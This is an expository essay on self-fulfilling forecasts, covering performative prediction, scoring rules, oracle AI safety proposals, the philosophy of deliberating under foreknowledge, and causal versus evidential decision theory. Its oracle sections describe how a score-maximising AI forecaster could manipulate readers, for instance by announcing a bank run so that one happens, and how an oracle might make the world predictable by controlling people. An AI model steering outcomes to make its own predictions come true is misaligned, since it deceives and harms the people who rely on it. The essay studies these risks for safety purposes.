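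Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast of this kind is guaranteed only if the published figures affect the outcome solely through the action. If a frightening forecast also keeps people at home whatever the government orders, publishing the two figures can make them wrong.

### Training on the effects of earlier forecasts

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative if they influence what they predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When banks later train a new model on the results of their loans, they are using data that the old model helped to produce.

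When predictions affect outcomes, a stable model is the most accurate one for the outcomes that result from using it, so retraining it on those outcomes changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest error when each possible model is judged on the outcomes it would produce. A stable forecast of a single probability is a fixed point, but an optimal forecast may not be.

Suppose a group of risky borrowers defaults with probability *f*(*p*) = 0.65 + 0.1*p*, where *p* is the bank's estimate. The estimate matches the true probability only at the fixed point, 72.2%, where the expected Brier score is 0.2006. If the bank says 75% instead, the true probability becomes 72.5% and the expected score improves to 0.2000, the best possible. The optimal forecast therefore overstates the risk and causes a few extra defaults.

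The reason is that, with feedback, the expected Brier score becomes

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The second term, the irreducible uncertainty, now also depends on *p* and is smallest when the event is almost certain or almost impossible. A forecaster can score better by accepting a small error in the first term if this reduces the second term by more.

Retraining is a way to find a stable model without using this opportunity. The bank publishes a forecast, sees what happens, fits the model to the results and publishes again. Suppose that visitors to another beach react more mildly, with *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If the first forecast is 80%, the next four are 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 53.3%. At the first beach they would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, and in the Covid example between 100% and 0%.

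Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the outcomes respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for errors. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. With squared error and a single probability, γ and β are equal. The condition then means that moving the forecast by one point always moves the true probability by less than one point. At the milder beach, ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to the fixed point. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

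They also show that, under similar assumptions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε. The distinction therefore matters little when people barely react to a forecast, and much more when a whole country consults the same forecaster.

The theory doesn't explain why people react as they do. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes reactions change smoothly as predictions change, while related approaches start from what people want. This makes the theory widely applicable, but someone still has to measure ε for each new audience.

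### What a reward for accuracy encourages

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it to, and whether it will start making self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story reasons that the machine's answer isn't separate from the observation it predicts, so the probability of the observation given the answer must be one. A mathematician is less sure that the machine would find a self-fulfilling answer, because its forecasts might just as well cycle or keep changing without ever settling.

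In the bank example, a machine that did learn to take its influence into account would announce that a run was certain, if it optimized only for its score and could anticipate how readers would react. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Announcing a certain run raises the true chance to 94.6% and scores 0.054, which is better than any other forecast. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, which leaves the true chance at 8% and scores 0.078.

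Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a forecaster without influence does best only by being honest. For each such rule, there is a mild reaction function whose only fixed point isn't the best-scoring forecast. If reaction functions vary smoothly and randomly enough, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

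They also derive a limit on the size of the misstatement. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, if moving the forecast by one point moves the truth by at most α points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most α times its distance from 50%. In the loan example this limit is 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 points, which equals the actual error. With α = 0.2, the error could be as large as 10 points, because a forecast can be up to 50 points from 50%. In simulations of 948 random reaction functions for questions with five possible answers, they found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, counting all five probabilities together.

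A different scoring rule can make the error on yes-or-no questions arbitrarily small, but it is impractical because it might have to offer an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the error that remains grows with the forecaster's influence. Even a rule that kept forecasts honest would leave the forecaster preferring some fixed points to others. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster would always prefer either the highest or the lowest one.

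Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that in a model with audits, a simple class of scoring rules discourages manipulation. This does not contradict the other results, because Chan considers only particular kinds of influence on yes-or-no questions.

Conditional forecasts have their own version of the problem. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, treatment A cures 50% of patients, treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor uses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 20% for A and 25% for B leads the doctor to choose B and has an expected score of 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody finds out about the lie about A because no patient gets A.

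One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well the patient does, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. Another is to score only the forecaster's own error, (*p* − *f*(*p*))², and leave out the uncertainty that even a perfect forecast would leave. But the true probability has to be estimated from results, and Boeken and colleagues' estimator needs at least two outcomes for each action, so it can't score a forecast of a one-off event such as a war. They also cite Hudson (2025), in which several forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss. That should help, because making the world more predictable would improve the rivals' scores too.

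Competition can also create the opposite incentive. Demski has pointed out that a prediction market rewards traders for improving on the current price, so a trader can profit by making the world more chaotic in ways other traders don't foresee.

How a machine learns may matter as much as how people score it. A training method can treat the outcome as given when it adjusts the forecast, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to fixed points or near them. Which fixed point they reach depends on where training starts, so the machine isn't choosing it to get a better score. This is safer, but a newspaper using such a method could still end up forecasting 90% for the bank.

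It is less clear what a machine would learn from historical data, which its own forecasts could not have affected. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses answers without considering their effects. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. Their worst case is an oracle that makes the world predictable by killing or controlling everyone in it. A bias on individual questions would be far from enough for that. The oracle would probably also have to choose answers that improve its score on future questions, and Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that ordinary training produces oracles that consider only one question at a time.

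Fixed points can also appear without any such motive. Suppose someone often asks a machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next forecasts reinforce it.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed rewarding an oracle only for forecasts that nobody has read. The operators pick a small share of questions at random, say one in a hundred, and seal the oracle's answers until the outcomes are known. They use only these answers to score and train the oracle, and people can read the rest. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the scored answers before the outcomes are known. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

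This also removes the choice between fixed points. If the chance of a bank run would be 15% without any published forecast, the oracle should report 15%, even if publishing a different figure would have made that figure accurate.

The method is slow and inefficient. If only one question in a hundred yields a training example, the operators need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 examples, and they have to wait for each outcome. They also have to do without the sealed answers, including any that contain warnings.

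A more basic problem is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, while most readers want to know what will happen. Once the newspaper publishes the 15% forecast, the true chance of a run falls to about 12.5%, which is close enough. But in the Covid example, the oracle would predict a certain outbreak, the government would order distancing, and there would be no outbreak. The forecast would have been correct if nobody had read it. It is useful as a warning, provided that readers understand this and don't conclude from the result that the oracle is unreliable.

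Sealing an answer doesn't always keep it secret. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask important questions more than once, perhaps in different words. If operators read one answer and seal another, the one they read can influence the outcome used to score the sealed one.

Having several oracles can undo the protection. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such an oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but it accounts for people reading the other's. The first oracle must therefore predict how the market will react to the second's forecast, which in turn takes the first's forecast into account. The two forecasts agree with each other and with the result only at a fixed point, so the self-fulfilling prophecies return.

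An oracle could avoid this by predicting a world in which nobody can build oracles. But Rubi and Johannes don't know how to train one to do that, because no such world exists to provide outcomes to train on. Its predictions would also be of little use on some subjects, such as policy on advanced AI.

### Foreseeing and steering

If a machine publicly predicts a bank run because that forecast scores best, the forecast succeeds partly by causing the run. An agent that can do more than publish forecasts has many more ways to make its predictions come true.

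*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. This is because it responds to whatever you play by choosing a move that helps it win.

The same argument is supposed to apply to AI systems acting in the world: as they get smarter, it becomes harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will reach their goal. This is convincing for chess when one program is far stronger than its opponent, because everyone knows the goal. If two programs are equally strong, knowing that both are trying to win doesn't help an observer predict which will succeed. Outside chess, an observer would first have to know what the AI was aiming for.

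When a powerful agent says it knows how things will turn out, it may be describing a plan. One way to check is to estimate how likely the outcome would be if the agent said and did nothing. For example, a company's AI might give a 95% chance that a rival will go bankrupt, when the chance would be only 5% if the AI stayed out of it. The forecast may be perfectly calibrated, but it mostly reflects the AI's power over the rival. For an earthquake, the two figures would be the same because the AI would have no effect on the outcome.

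Some researchers consider steering part of a forecaster's job. In Perdomo's example with a jump at 50%, the randomised forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated but have an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in that example. Forecasting 0% or 100% would push the true probability to 1% or 99%, with an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should actively steer outcomes. That follows if accuracy is the only aim, as the comparison assumes. But by that standard, steering towards 0% is as good as steering towards 100%, and the difference would matter a great deal to depositors if the event were a bank run. Perdomo also notes that forecasters can be scored on whether the outcome is a good one. Somebody then has to specify what counts as good, and avoiding that problem was much of the appeal of a machine that only answers questions.

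People were already debating whether such machines would be safe long before Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020. In a paper described on *Oracle AI*, a reference page from the forum LessWrong, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act. The page also summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that every oracle must behave like an agent. To be right, an oracle has to select a few correct beliefs from among a vast number of wrong ones, which Yudkowsky regards as pursuing a goal. More computing power would help the oracle achieve that goal, so it might try to get more.

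The ability to find one right answer among countless wrong ones doesn't imply a drive to acquire better hardware. A pocket calculator has the ability without the drive. To seek a better processor, a machine would have to compare actions by their effects on the world, as well as comparing answers by how well they fit the evidence. Training could produce a predictor that does this, particularly if its score depends on outcomes it can influence. ForecastBench and similar tests are unlikely to reveal it, because an entrant's answers have almost no effect on the events being forecast.

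## Whether you can still decide once you know what you will do

Depositors who read a forecast of a bank run learn what other people are likely to do. The agent with the timelines could also tell you what you will do, for instance that you will turn down a job next week. If you believe this, you may seem to have nothing left to decide.

### The idle argument

This worry is more than two thousand years old. In *On Fate*, Cicero describes what the Greeks called the idle argument, according to which it is pointless for a sick person to call a doctor. The person is either going to recover or not, and whichever it is will happen whether or not anyone calls one.

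The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate determines everything, but he rejected this argument. He said that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that bring them about. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, he has to sleep with a woman to have one. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he needs an opponent. In the same way, if the patient is going to recover, it may be because somebody is going to call a doctor.

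The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Even if the patient will recover, it may be false that the patient would recover without a doctor. If the town on the rising river will stay dry, that could be because the council will build its flood wall. A councillor who concluded that the wall was unnecessary, and got the council to drop it, would raise the chance of a flood from 5% to 60%.

So effort can matter even if the future is fixed. But Chrysippus's patient doesn't yet know what will happen. It is harder to say whether people who already know what they will do can still decide whether to do it.

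### Can you put odds on your own choice?

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought you can't decide what to do if you already know what you will do, a view he summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak version is that you can't be certain which option you will take while you are still choosing. The strong version is that you can't even assign probabilities to your options while choosing, so you couldn't accept a forecast that you were 70% likely to turn down a job offer.

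Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, who give the main arguments for the strong version, treat probabilities as betting rates. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains. If $90 is both the most you would pay for it and the least you would sell it for, your probability of rain is 45%. Your price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains should then be $45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that bets on your own actions don't behave like this. Suppose you would rather stay in than go for a walk, and would walk only if it earned you more than $4. Someone offers you a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if you walk. You should take it and walk, because you will gain $5. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds, but you should refuse it, because the $2 gain is less than you need to make walking worthwhile. Your willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so you have no betting rate for the walk.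 If probabilities are betting rates, you have no probability for it either.

Levi's argument starts from a case in which you prefer the walk. Say that it is worth $10 to you and staying in is worth $7, and that someone offers you a bet that costs $4 and pays $5 if you walk. You now have four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | $11 | $10 |
| Stay in | $3 | $7 |

Walking and taking the bet is the best option at any price below $5. You would therefore pay up to $5 for a bet that pays $5 if you walk, which is a betting rate of 100%. If that rate is your probability, you are certain that you will walk. Levi then adds the weak version of the thesis, on which anything you are certain you won't do is not an option for you. Staying in is therefore no longer an option, and neither is any inferior option in any other decision, so the rules of rational choice would never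 have anything to rule out. To avoid this, Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that you shouldn't assign probabilities to the options you are choosing between. Levi's claim is that such probabilities would be useless in deliberation, not that assigning them is contradictory.

Rabinowicz replies that the table shows only that you would accept the bet together with the walk, not that you would accept it by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but accelerating is a bad idea if the driver isn't sure of changing lanes. Similarly, if you aren't sure that you will walk, you have good reason to refuse a bet that costs $5 and pays $5. Levi answers that this doubt doesn't arise, because you control both the bet and the walk and are choosing them together.

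Levi may be right about that, but the offer of a bet has changed the decision whose probability it was supposed to measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve a choice. You are confident that you will fall asleep tonight. If you then make a bet that pays a million dollars if you do, your confidence drops sharply, because you can imagine yourself at 5 a.m. desperately trying to sleep. You still had an opinion before the bet, but betting rates are a bad measure of probability when the bet affects the event, and bets on your own choices usually do.

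Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid this problem. You agree to a price for a bet on your walk with no idea whether you will have to buy or sell it, so the agreement gives you no extra reason to walk or to stay in. Suppose you think you are 70% likely to walk, and the bet pays $1 if you do. The only price that avoids an expected loss on either side is 70 cents. At 60 cents you would lose an average of 10 cents as the seller, and at 80 cents you would lose the same amount as the buyer. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about which side of a bet they will be on, but the example shows that your behaviour could in principle reveal the probability you assign to your own choice.

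Hájek also rejects Levi's claim that the rules of rational choice would have no use. You might be certain that you will choose sensibly but still need to deliberate to find out which option is sensible. Being certain that you won't do something also doesn't make you unable to do it. If a restaurant served shots of petrol, you could order one with dinner, even though you are sure that you won't.

### What such a forecast is good for

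Spohn had a simpler argument too. The probability that you will do something plays no part in deciding whether to do it, so there is no reason to suppose that you have such a probability. The decision theorist James Joyce accepts the first half of this but not the second, in a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* The expected value of an act *A* is

Σ *P*(*S* if you do *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*),

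where the sum covers every state *S* the world might be in and *u* is how good the result would be. The probability that you will do *A* doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Joyce concludes that having one does no harm, and that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains why the opposite reasoning fails too. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and you treat this as a reason to get up. Once this convinces you, you are no longer likely to stay in bed, so your reason is gone. One exception is someone who enjoys defying predictions, mentioned in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, for whom a forecast is a good reason to do something else.

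Probabilities for your own choices also have uses that don't appear in the formula. Rabinowicz suggests that they help you decide which options are worth your time. Hájek imagines someone choosing between two universities when one of them raises its offer by $10,000. We would naturally say that this person is now more likely to accept that offer, though they haven't decided yet. The strong version of the thesis also has strange consequences. Suppose you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your spouse will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can't have a probability for going to Iraq, you can't have one for your spouse being worried either.

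The two sides may be closer than they seem. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price defend a core of the thesis but think some of the dispute comes from different uses of words such as "credence", the usual term for a personal probability. Hájek reports that Price now allows that people may have such probabilities while deliberating, but thinks they are "muted", meaning they don't guide the decision. It is hard to dispute that they don't guide it, because a forecast of what you are about to choose normally gives you no reason to choose it, even if you accept the forecast.

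White points out that Spohn and Levi's arguments apply only to the choice you are making now. Forecasts of your later choices can matter a great deal. If you expect to say something cruel once your mother is on the phone, that may be a good reason not to call, even though it would be better to call and be kind.

### Certain, but still up to you

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that you can be certain of what you will choose and still have to choose it. You can conclude that you will lose a match in two ways. You might predict it because the evidence suggests that your opponent is better, or you might decide to lose, perhaps to save your strength for another match. However much evidence you collect about whether you will lose, you still have to decide whether to lose, and your reasons help you decide that.

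In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. This belief doesn't make you walk. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and you will decide because something about walking seems good to you.

Hieronymi thinks that people who see a conflict between certainty and choice are confusing certainty with imperviousness. An outcome is impervious if nothing you decide will affect it. An outcome can be certain without being impervious, and the other way round:

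| | Impervious to your decisions | Depends on your decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | You will die some day | You will marry the partner you love |
| Uncertain | A genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever you do | You will take one of two equally attractive jobs |

Deciding makes sense when the outcome depends on your decision, even if you already know what the outcome will be. With the genetic condition, you don't know whether the illness will develop, but you can't decide whether it will, so you can only plan around it. The marriage will happen only if you decide to go through with it, so it would be absurd to sit back and wait for it just because you know it will happen. The idle argument wrongly assumes that your decisions can't affect an outcome that is certain.

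You might object that you are certain about the marriage only because you have already decided. Hieronymi replies with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement so much that you are confident too. But the decision is complicated, and you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to, so you still have to think it through. You don't need to forget the prediction as you come to see the reasons for adopting, and if anything, you become more impressed by how well your friend knows you.

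In a stranger version, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure that you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, with a warm coffee in hand, you decide to stay on the couch. You remain confident that they will somehow change your mind, and at 7:30 you decide to go after all. You could make both decisions without doubting that the neuroscientists would succeed.

Another objection is that choosing requires an open future, and a future can't be both open and certain. Hieronymi answers that the future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on your decision, and it can depend on your decision even when you know what you will decide.

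The distinction also helps with forecasts well short of certain. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One has kept about 30% of past resolutions to exercise and may give up training. The other would certainly keep training but has only a 30% chance of winning an entry in the lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but Vavova argues that the first runner would be wrong to treat the training as a lottery, because sticking to it is up to the runner.

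This doesn't make 30% the wrong figure for the first runner, but the two runners can do different things about it. The runner who needs luck can only wait for the draw or look for another race, while the one who tends to give up can find a training partner, which may improve the odds. Vavova similarly says that smokers should take the high failure rate as a reason to get support before they try to quit.

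### When you foresee a bad choice

In all of Hieronymi's happy cases, you expect to do what you think you should do, but often the two differ. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, has good reason to write a review but knows from experience that it won't get written. Hieronymi advises looking first for a way to change the forecast, such as a side bet that makes it expensive not to finish. If nothing will work, Procrastinate should decline the invitation so that somebody reliable can write the review.

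People can give in to such a forecast too easily. White imagines a friend who has come into a lot of money and says, "I'm probably going to take it to the track and gamble it away." The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists on only making a prediction. The prediction may well be accurate, but the friend is treating a choice as something outside their control.

Another of White's characters, Pierre, is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later. So he tells the secret now, while it will make him popular. In a different version, he tells it now because letting it slip later would do the friend much more harm. Pierre acts on the same forecast in both versions, but his reason for telling is acceptable only in the second. White concludes that you may use a forecast of your own bad behaviour to limit the damage, but not to enjoy benefits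 you would have had to give up if you were a better person. Hieronymi largely agrees, and adds that planning around your own weakness doesn't have to be an attempt to escape responsibility.

### Evidence from outside the decision

Some philosophers still think that you can't reasonably deliberate once you are certain what you will do, at least if that certainty doesn't come from your own decision. On this view, deliberation is meant to settle what you will do, so it has nothing left to achieve if other evidence has already settled it. We rarely notice this limit because we have records of the past but not of the future, though a time traveller could have both.

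Suppose a time traveller called Tim wants to go back and kill his grandfather, who was then a young man, but has photographs and letters showing that his grandfather lived to be old. If Tim takes this evidence seriously, he knows that he won't succeed, so it would be unreasonable to deliberate about whether to kill his grandfather. Hieronymi's account gives the same result. Tim should treat his grandfather's survival as impervious to his decision, because something will stop him whatever he decides.

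The two views differ when the time traveller wants what is going to happen. Suppose that Tam travels back to kill her grandfather, finds a sickly boy who isn't expected to survive the winter, and takes pity on him. She knows from family records that he survived. Defenders of the restriction say that she can't reasonably deliberate about whether he is to live, but that she can still deliberate about whether to buy him medicine if she doesn't know whether she will. If she also finds a receipt showing that she bought it, on their view she can't reasonably deliberate about that either.

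That seems wrong. Her evidence shows that she buys the medicine and he survives, but not that he would have survived without it. He may live because she decides to help, which was Chrysippus's point about the doctor. The restriction is right about Tim, who has evidence that trying is futile, but Tam may have evidence that her own effort succeeds.

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, applies the restriction to a being that knows everything. The argument has three premises:

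1. Someone who is certain of a future action, on grounds other than their own deliberation, can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of all its actions on such grounds, since it knows the laws of nature, the state of its own brain and everything that its actions will cause.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. This matters in ethics because some philosophers, including Michael Smith, say that what you have most reason to do is what a perfectly rational and fully informed version of you would do or advise. If Baker is right, no such adviser could exist. It wouldn't help if the adviser made all its plans first and became omniscient afterwards, because it would have made those plans without full information.

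David Hunt, a philosopher of religion, has objected that an earlier argument of this kind is fatalistic, because the fact that you will do something doesn't mean that you have to. Baker replies that an omniscient agent does have to do what it will do. Such an agent can't rationally give up its certainty that it will do *A*, and it can't rationally decide against *A* while it remains certain. Since it is perfectly rational, it can't choose anything but *A*, so the alternatives are not in its power.

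This reply doesn't fully support Baker's conclusion. You might be certain that you will tell the truth in court because you know how much you care about being honest. You couldn't rationally decide to lie while remaining certain of this, but you will still tell the truth only because you decide to. The omniscient agent already knows every fact that could bear on its choice, so it doesn't need to work through the reasons as you do when you think about adopting a child. Baker is therefore probably right that it couldn't deliberate in the sense of investigating what to do, but this doesn't show that it couldn't decide or act for reasons. No actual machine is in this position, since none could hold a full description of its own future states.

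### Which futures could you foresee?

If you foresaw that you were about to do something stupid, you would normally do something else. A proposal known as the principle of satisfying foreknowledge turns this into a rule. It assumes that you always choose whatever has the highest expected value, as causal decision theory calculates it. Suppose you know that you will do *a*\* and that the result will be *o*\*. If some other act looked at least as good, the argument goes, you might do that instead, and then you wouldn't have known what you would do. So for every alternative *a*′,

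*EU*(*a*′) < *EU*(*a*\*).

Three cases show how this is supposed to work. In each, you may open one of three boxes.

- **One box holds $100 and two are empty.** You learn that you will open box 1 and find nothing. The money must then be in one of the other two boxes, so opening either is worth $50 on average. You would switch, so you can't have foreseen this. The only thing you could foresee is opening the box with the money.
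- **One box holds $100, one is empty and one contains a bomb.** You again learn that you will open box 1 and find nothing. Each of the other boxes now has a 50% chance of containing the bomb, so you are glad to stay with box 1. This future is disappointing, but you can foresee it.
- **All three boxes are empty, but you believe that one holds $100.** Whichever box you open, you will find nothing. But if you learned in advance which box it would be, you would open a different one. You therefore can't foresee what you will do at all.

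One problem with the derivation is that it ignores ties. If you know that two boxes each hold $100, you might well foresee yourself opening the left one. A maximiser can pick any of the options tied for best, so the argument supports only the claim that no alternative looks better than the one you foresee choosing, with ≤ in place of <.

The assumption that you always maximise is a bigger problem. People often foresee their own weakness. Professor Procrastinate can foresee not writing the review while knowing that it would be better to write it. You could also foresee a slip or an accident, such as reaching for box 2 and knocking box 1 open by mistake.

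The principle also requires the message to be specific. In the first case, suppose you learn only that you will find nothing. You have no particular box to avoid, so you open one of the three, and it is empty. An unwelcome future can therefore be foreseeable if you don't know which of your actions leads to it. Oedipus, for example, learns that he will kill his father and does everything he can to prevent it, but he doesn't know who his father is. Hieronymi notes that Oedipus's resolve never wavered and that the Fates had to use deception.

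A narrower principle still holds after these corrections. If you know exactly what you will do and what will come of it, and you will choose by comparing expected values, then no alternative can look better to you when you choose. Like a fixed point, this is a condition of consistency, and it allows bad futures. If all your options are terrible, you can foresee yourself taking the least terrible one. In the third case, you will find an empty box whatever anyone tells you. The principle only rules out your being told exactly which box you will pick, believing it, and still being free to pick another.

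### Whether foreknowledge comes too late to use

Philosophers of religion have a similar debate about God. In what they call simple foreknowledge, God sees what will happen, including what people will freely choose, without working it out from causes. William Hasker and John Sanders argue that this would give God no more control over events than having no foreknowledge. Both are open theists, who believe that God doesn't know for certain what people will freely do, so if their argument is right, the God they believe in loses no control by lacking simple foreknowledge.

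Suppose God sees that a landslide will bury a bus on Tuesday. Then the accident will happen, and it is too late to use the knowledge to save the bus, because if God saved it, there would have been no such accident to see. God also sees every divine action in advance, so what God sees already includes whatever God will do about the bus.

Sanders considers whether it would help if God learned about the future in stages. God might look as far ahead as Monday, decide what to do then, and look at Tuesday afterwards. But on Monday, God would know only what had happened up to that point, which a God without foreknowledge would also know by waiting until then.

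Hunt and Dean Zimmerman have both defended the usefulness of simple foreknowledge. The most convincing reply is that knowing about one event can guide actions that have no effect on that event. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, both players show their hands at the same moment. If you know that your opponent will show rock, you can show paper and win. Your choice doesn't change your opponent's, so it doesn't make your knowledge false. Without foreknowledge, you would win only a third of the time against an opponent who chose at random.

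The bus can be saved in the same way, as long as God knows about the landslide and decides what to do before taking the fate of the bus into account. God can then send the bus down another road, and the landslide still happens as foreseen, but onto an empty road. For a God who knows everything at once, "before" has to refer to the order of explanation, not to time. The knowledge of the landslide explains the decision, and the decision explains why the bus is safe. God can't base a decision on knowledge of that decision's own results, because the explanation would then be circular, as with the time traveller who dictates Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare.

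The same limit would apply to people with an oracle that really received news from the future. Suppose it tells a city council that an earthquake will strike on Friday and that forty people will die. The council can act on the news of the earthquake, because moving people out of weak buildings won't stop the ground from shaking. But the number of deaths already reflects whatever the city is going to do, so the council can't use it in the same way. If the council read the number and cancelled the evacuation, it would be making the patient's mistake, since the number may be forty and not four thousand because the evacuation goes ahead.

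## How to choose when the outcome or your choice has been foreseen

If an oracle tells you what will happen, or a machine has already predicted what you will do, you still have to choose. Decision theorists have two main rules for this. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would bring about the best results in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Let *A* be an act, *S* a state the world might be in, and *u* the value of the result. The two rules maximise different sums:

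CDT: *U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S* if you do *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

EDT: *V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ only in the probabilities they use. CDT uses a causal forecast and EDT uses a conditional one. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex and not a Timex is evidence that you are rich, but going out and buying a Rolex makes you poorer.

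EDT doesn't tell poor people to buy expensive watches, because people who know their bank balance learn nothing about it from what they buy. Huttegger (2023) notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the two rules agree as long as acts are evidence for good outcomes only to the extent that they cause them. For example, both rules give the town on the rising river the same advice about its flood wall. Foresight is one of the few things that can make them disagree.

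### When you know the outcome

Someone offers you a bet on the upcoming toss of a fair coin. It costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so you either gain $100 or lose $50. Based on the chances alone, the bet is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25. Before you answer, an oracle with news from the future tells you the coin will land tails. Gallow calls this case "foreknown loss".

You obviously shouldn't bet. EDT agrees, because learning that you had bet would mean learning that you had lost $50. But some versions of CDT recommend betting. On Gallow's reading, the philosopher David Lewis took the probability in the CDT formula to be the objective chance at the moment of choice. The coin is fair, so that chance is 50% whatever the oracle has said. On this version of CDT, the bet is therefore still worth $25, and you should take it even though you know you will lose.

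Some philosophers, including Jack Spencer, avoid this by denying that the chance is still 50% once you know the coin will land tails. Gallow keeps the chance at 50% and changes how we work out what would happen if you bet. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser observed that it now seems certain, not just 50% likely, that you would have won if you had bet. Betting would not have affected the coin, so when we imagine you betting, we imagine the coin still landing heads.

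Gallow generalizes this into a requirement to hold fixed everything your choice doesn't affect when you consider a different choice. The coin will land tails and your bet can't change that, so betting would lose $50, and under CDT you should now refuse. Holding the landing fixed only for the act you actually perform isn't enough, because the bet would then be worth 25 − 75*c* dollars, where *c* is your probability of betting. You should refuse if you are more than one-third likely to bet, but deciding to refuse lowers *c* and makes the bet look good again.

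The requirement helps less when your choice does affect the outcome. Suppose a pauper has to go into battle tomorrow, with a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it. The armour would cost the pauper's life savings, and staying alive matters ten times as much as keeping them. An oracle says that the pauper will survive. If the pauper fully trusts the oracle, EDT recommends skipping the armour, since surviving with savings (worth 11) is better news than surviving without them (worth 10).

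CDT's advice depends on how likely the pauper thinks they are to buy the armour. If that probability is *c*, then on Gallow's figures, buying is worth 9 + *c* and not buying is worth 11 − 9*c*, so buying is better if *c* is above 20% and worse if it is below. The armour probably saves the life of a pauper who buys it, while a pauper who doesn't buy it turns out not to have needed it.

A little doubt about the oracle is enough for EDT to recommend armour. Suppose the oracle says "you will survive" to 98% of the people who will survive and 2% of those who will die. After hearing this, a pauper has only an 84% chance of surviving without armour, against 99.8% with it. Going without armour looks sensible only when the oracle is right nearly 99% of the time.

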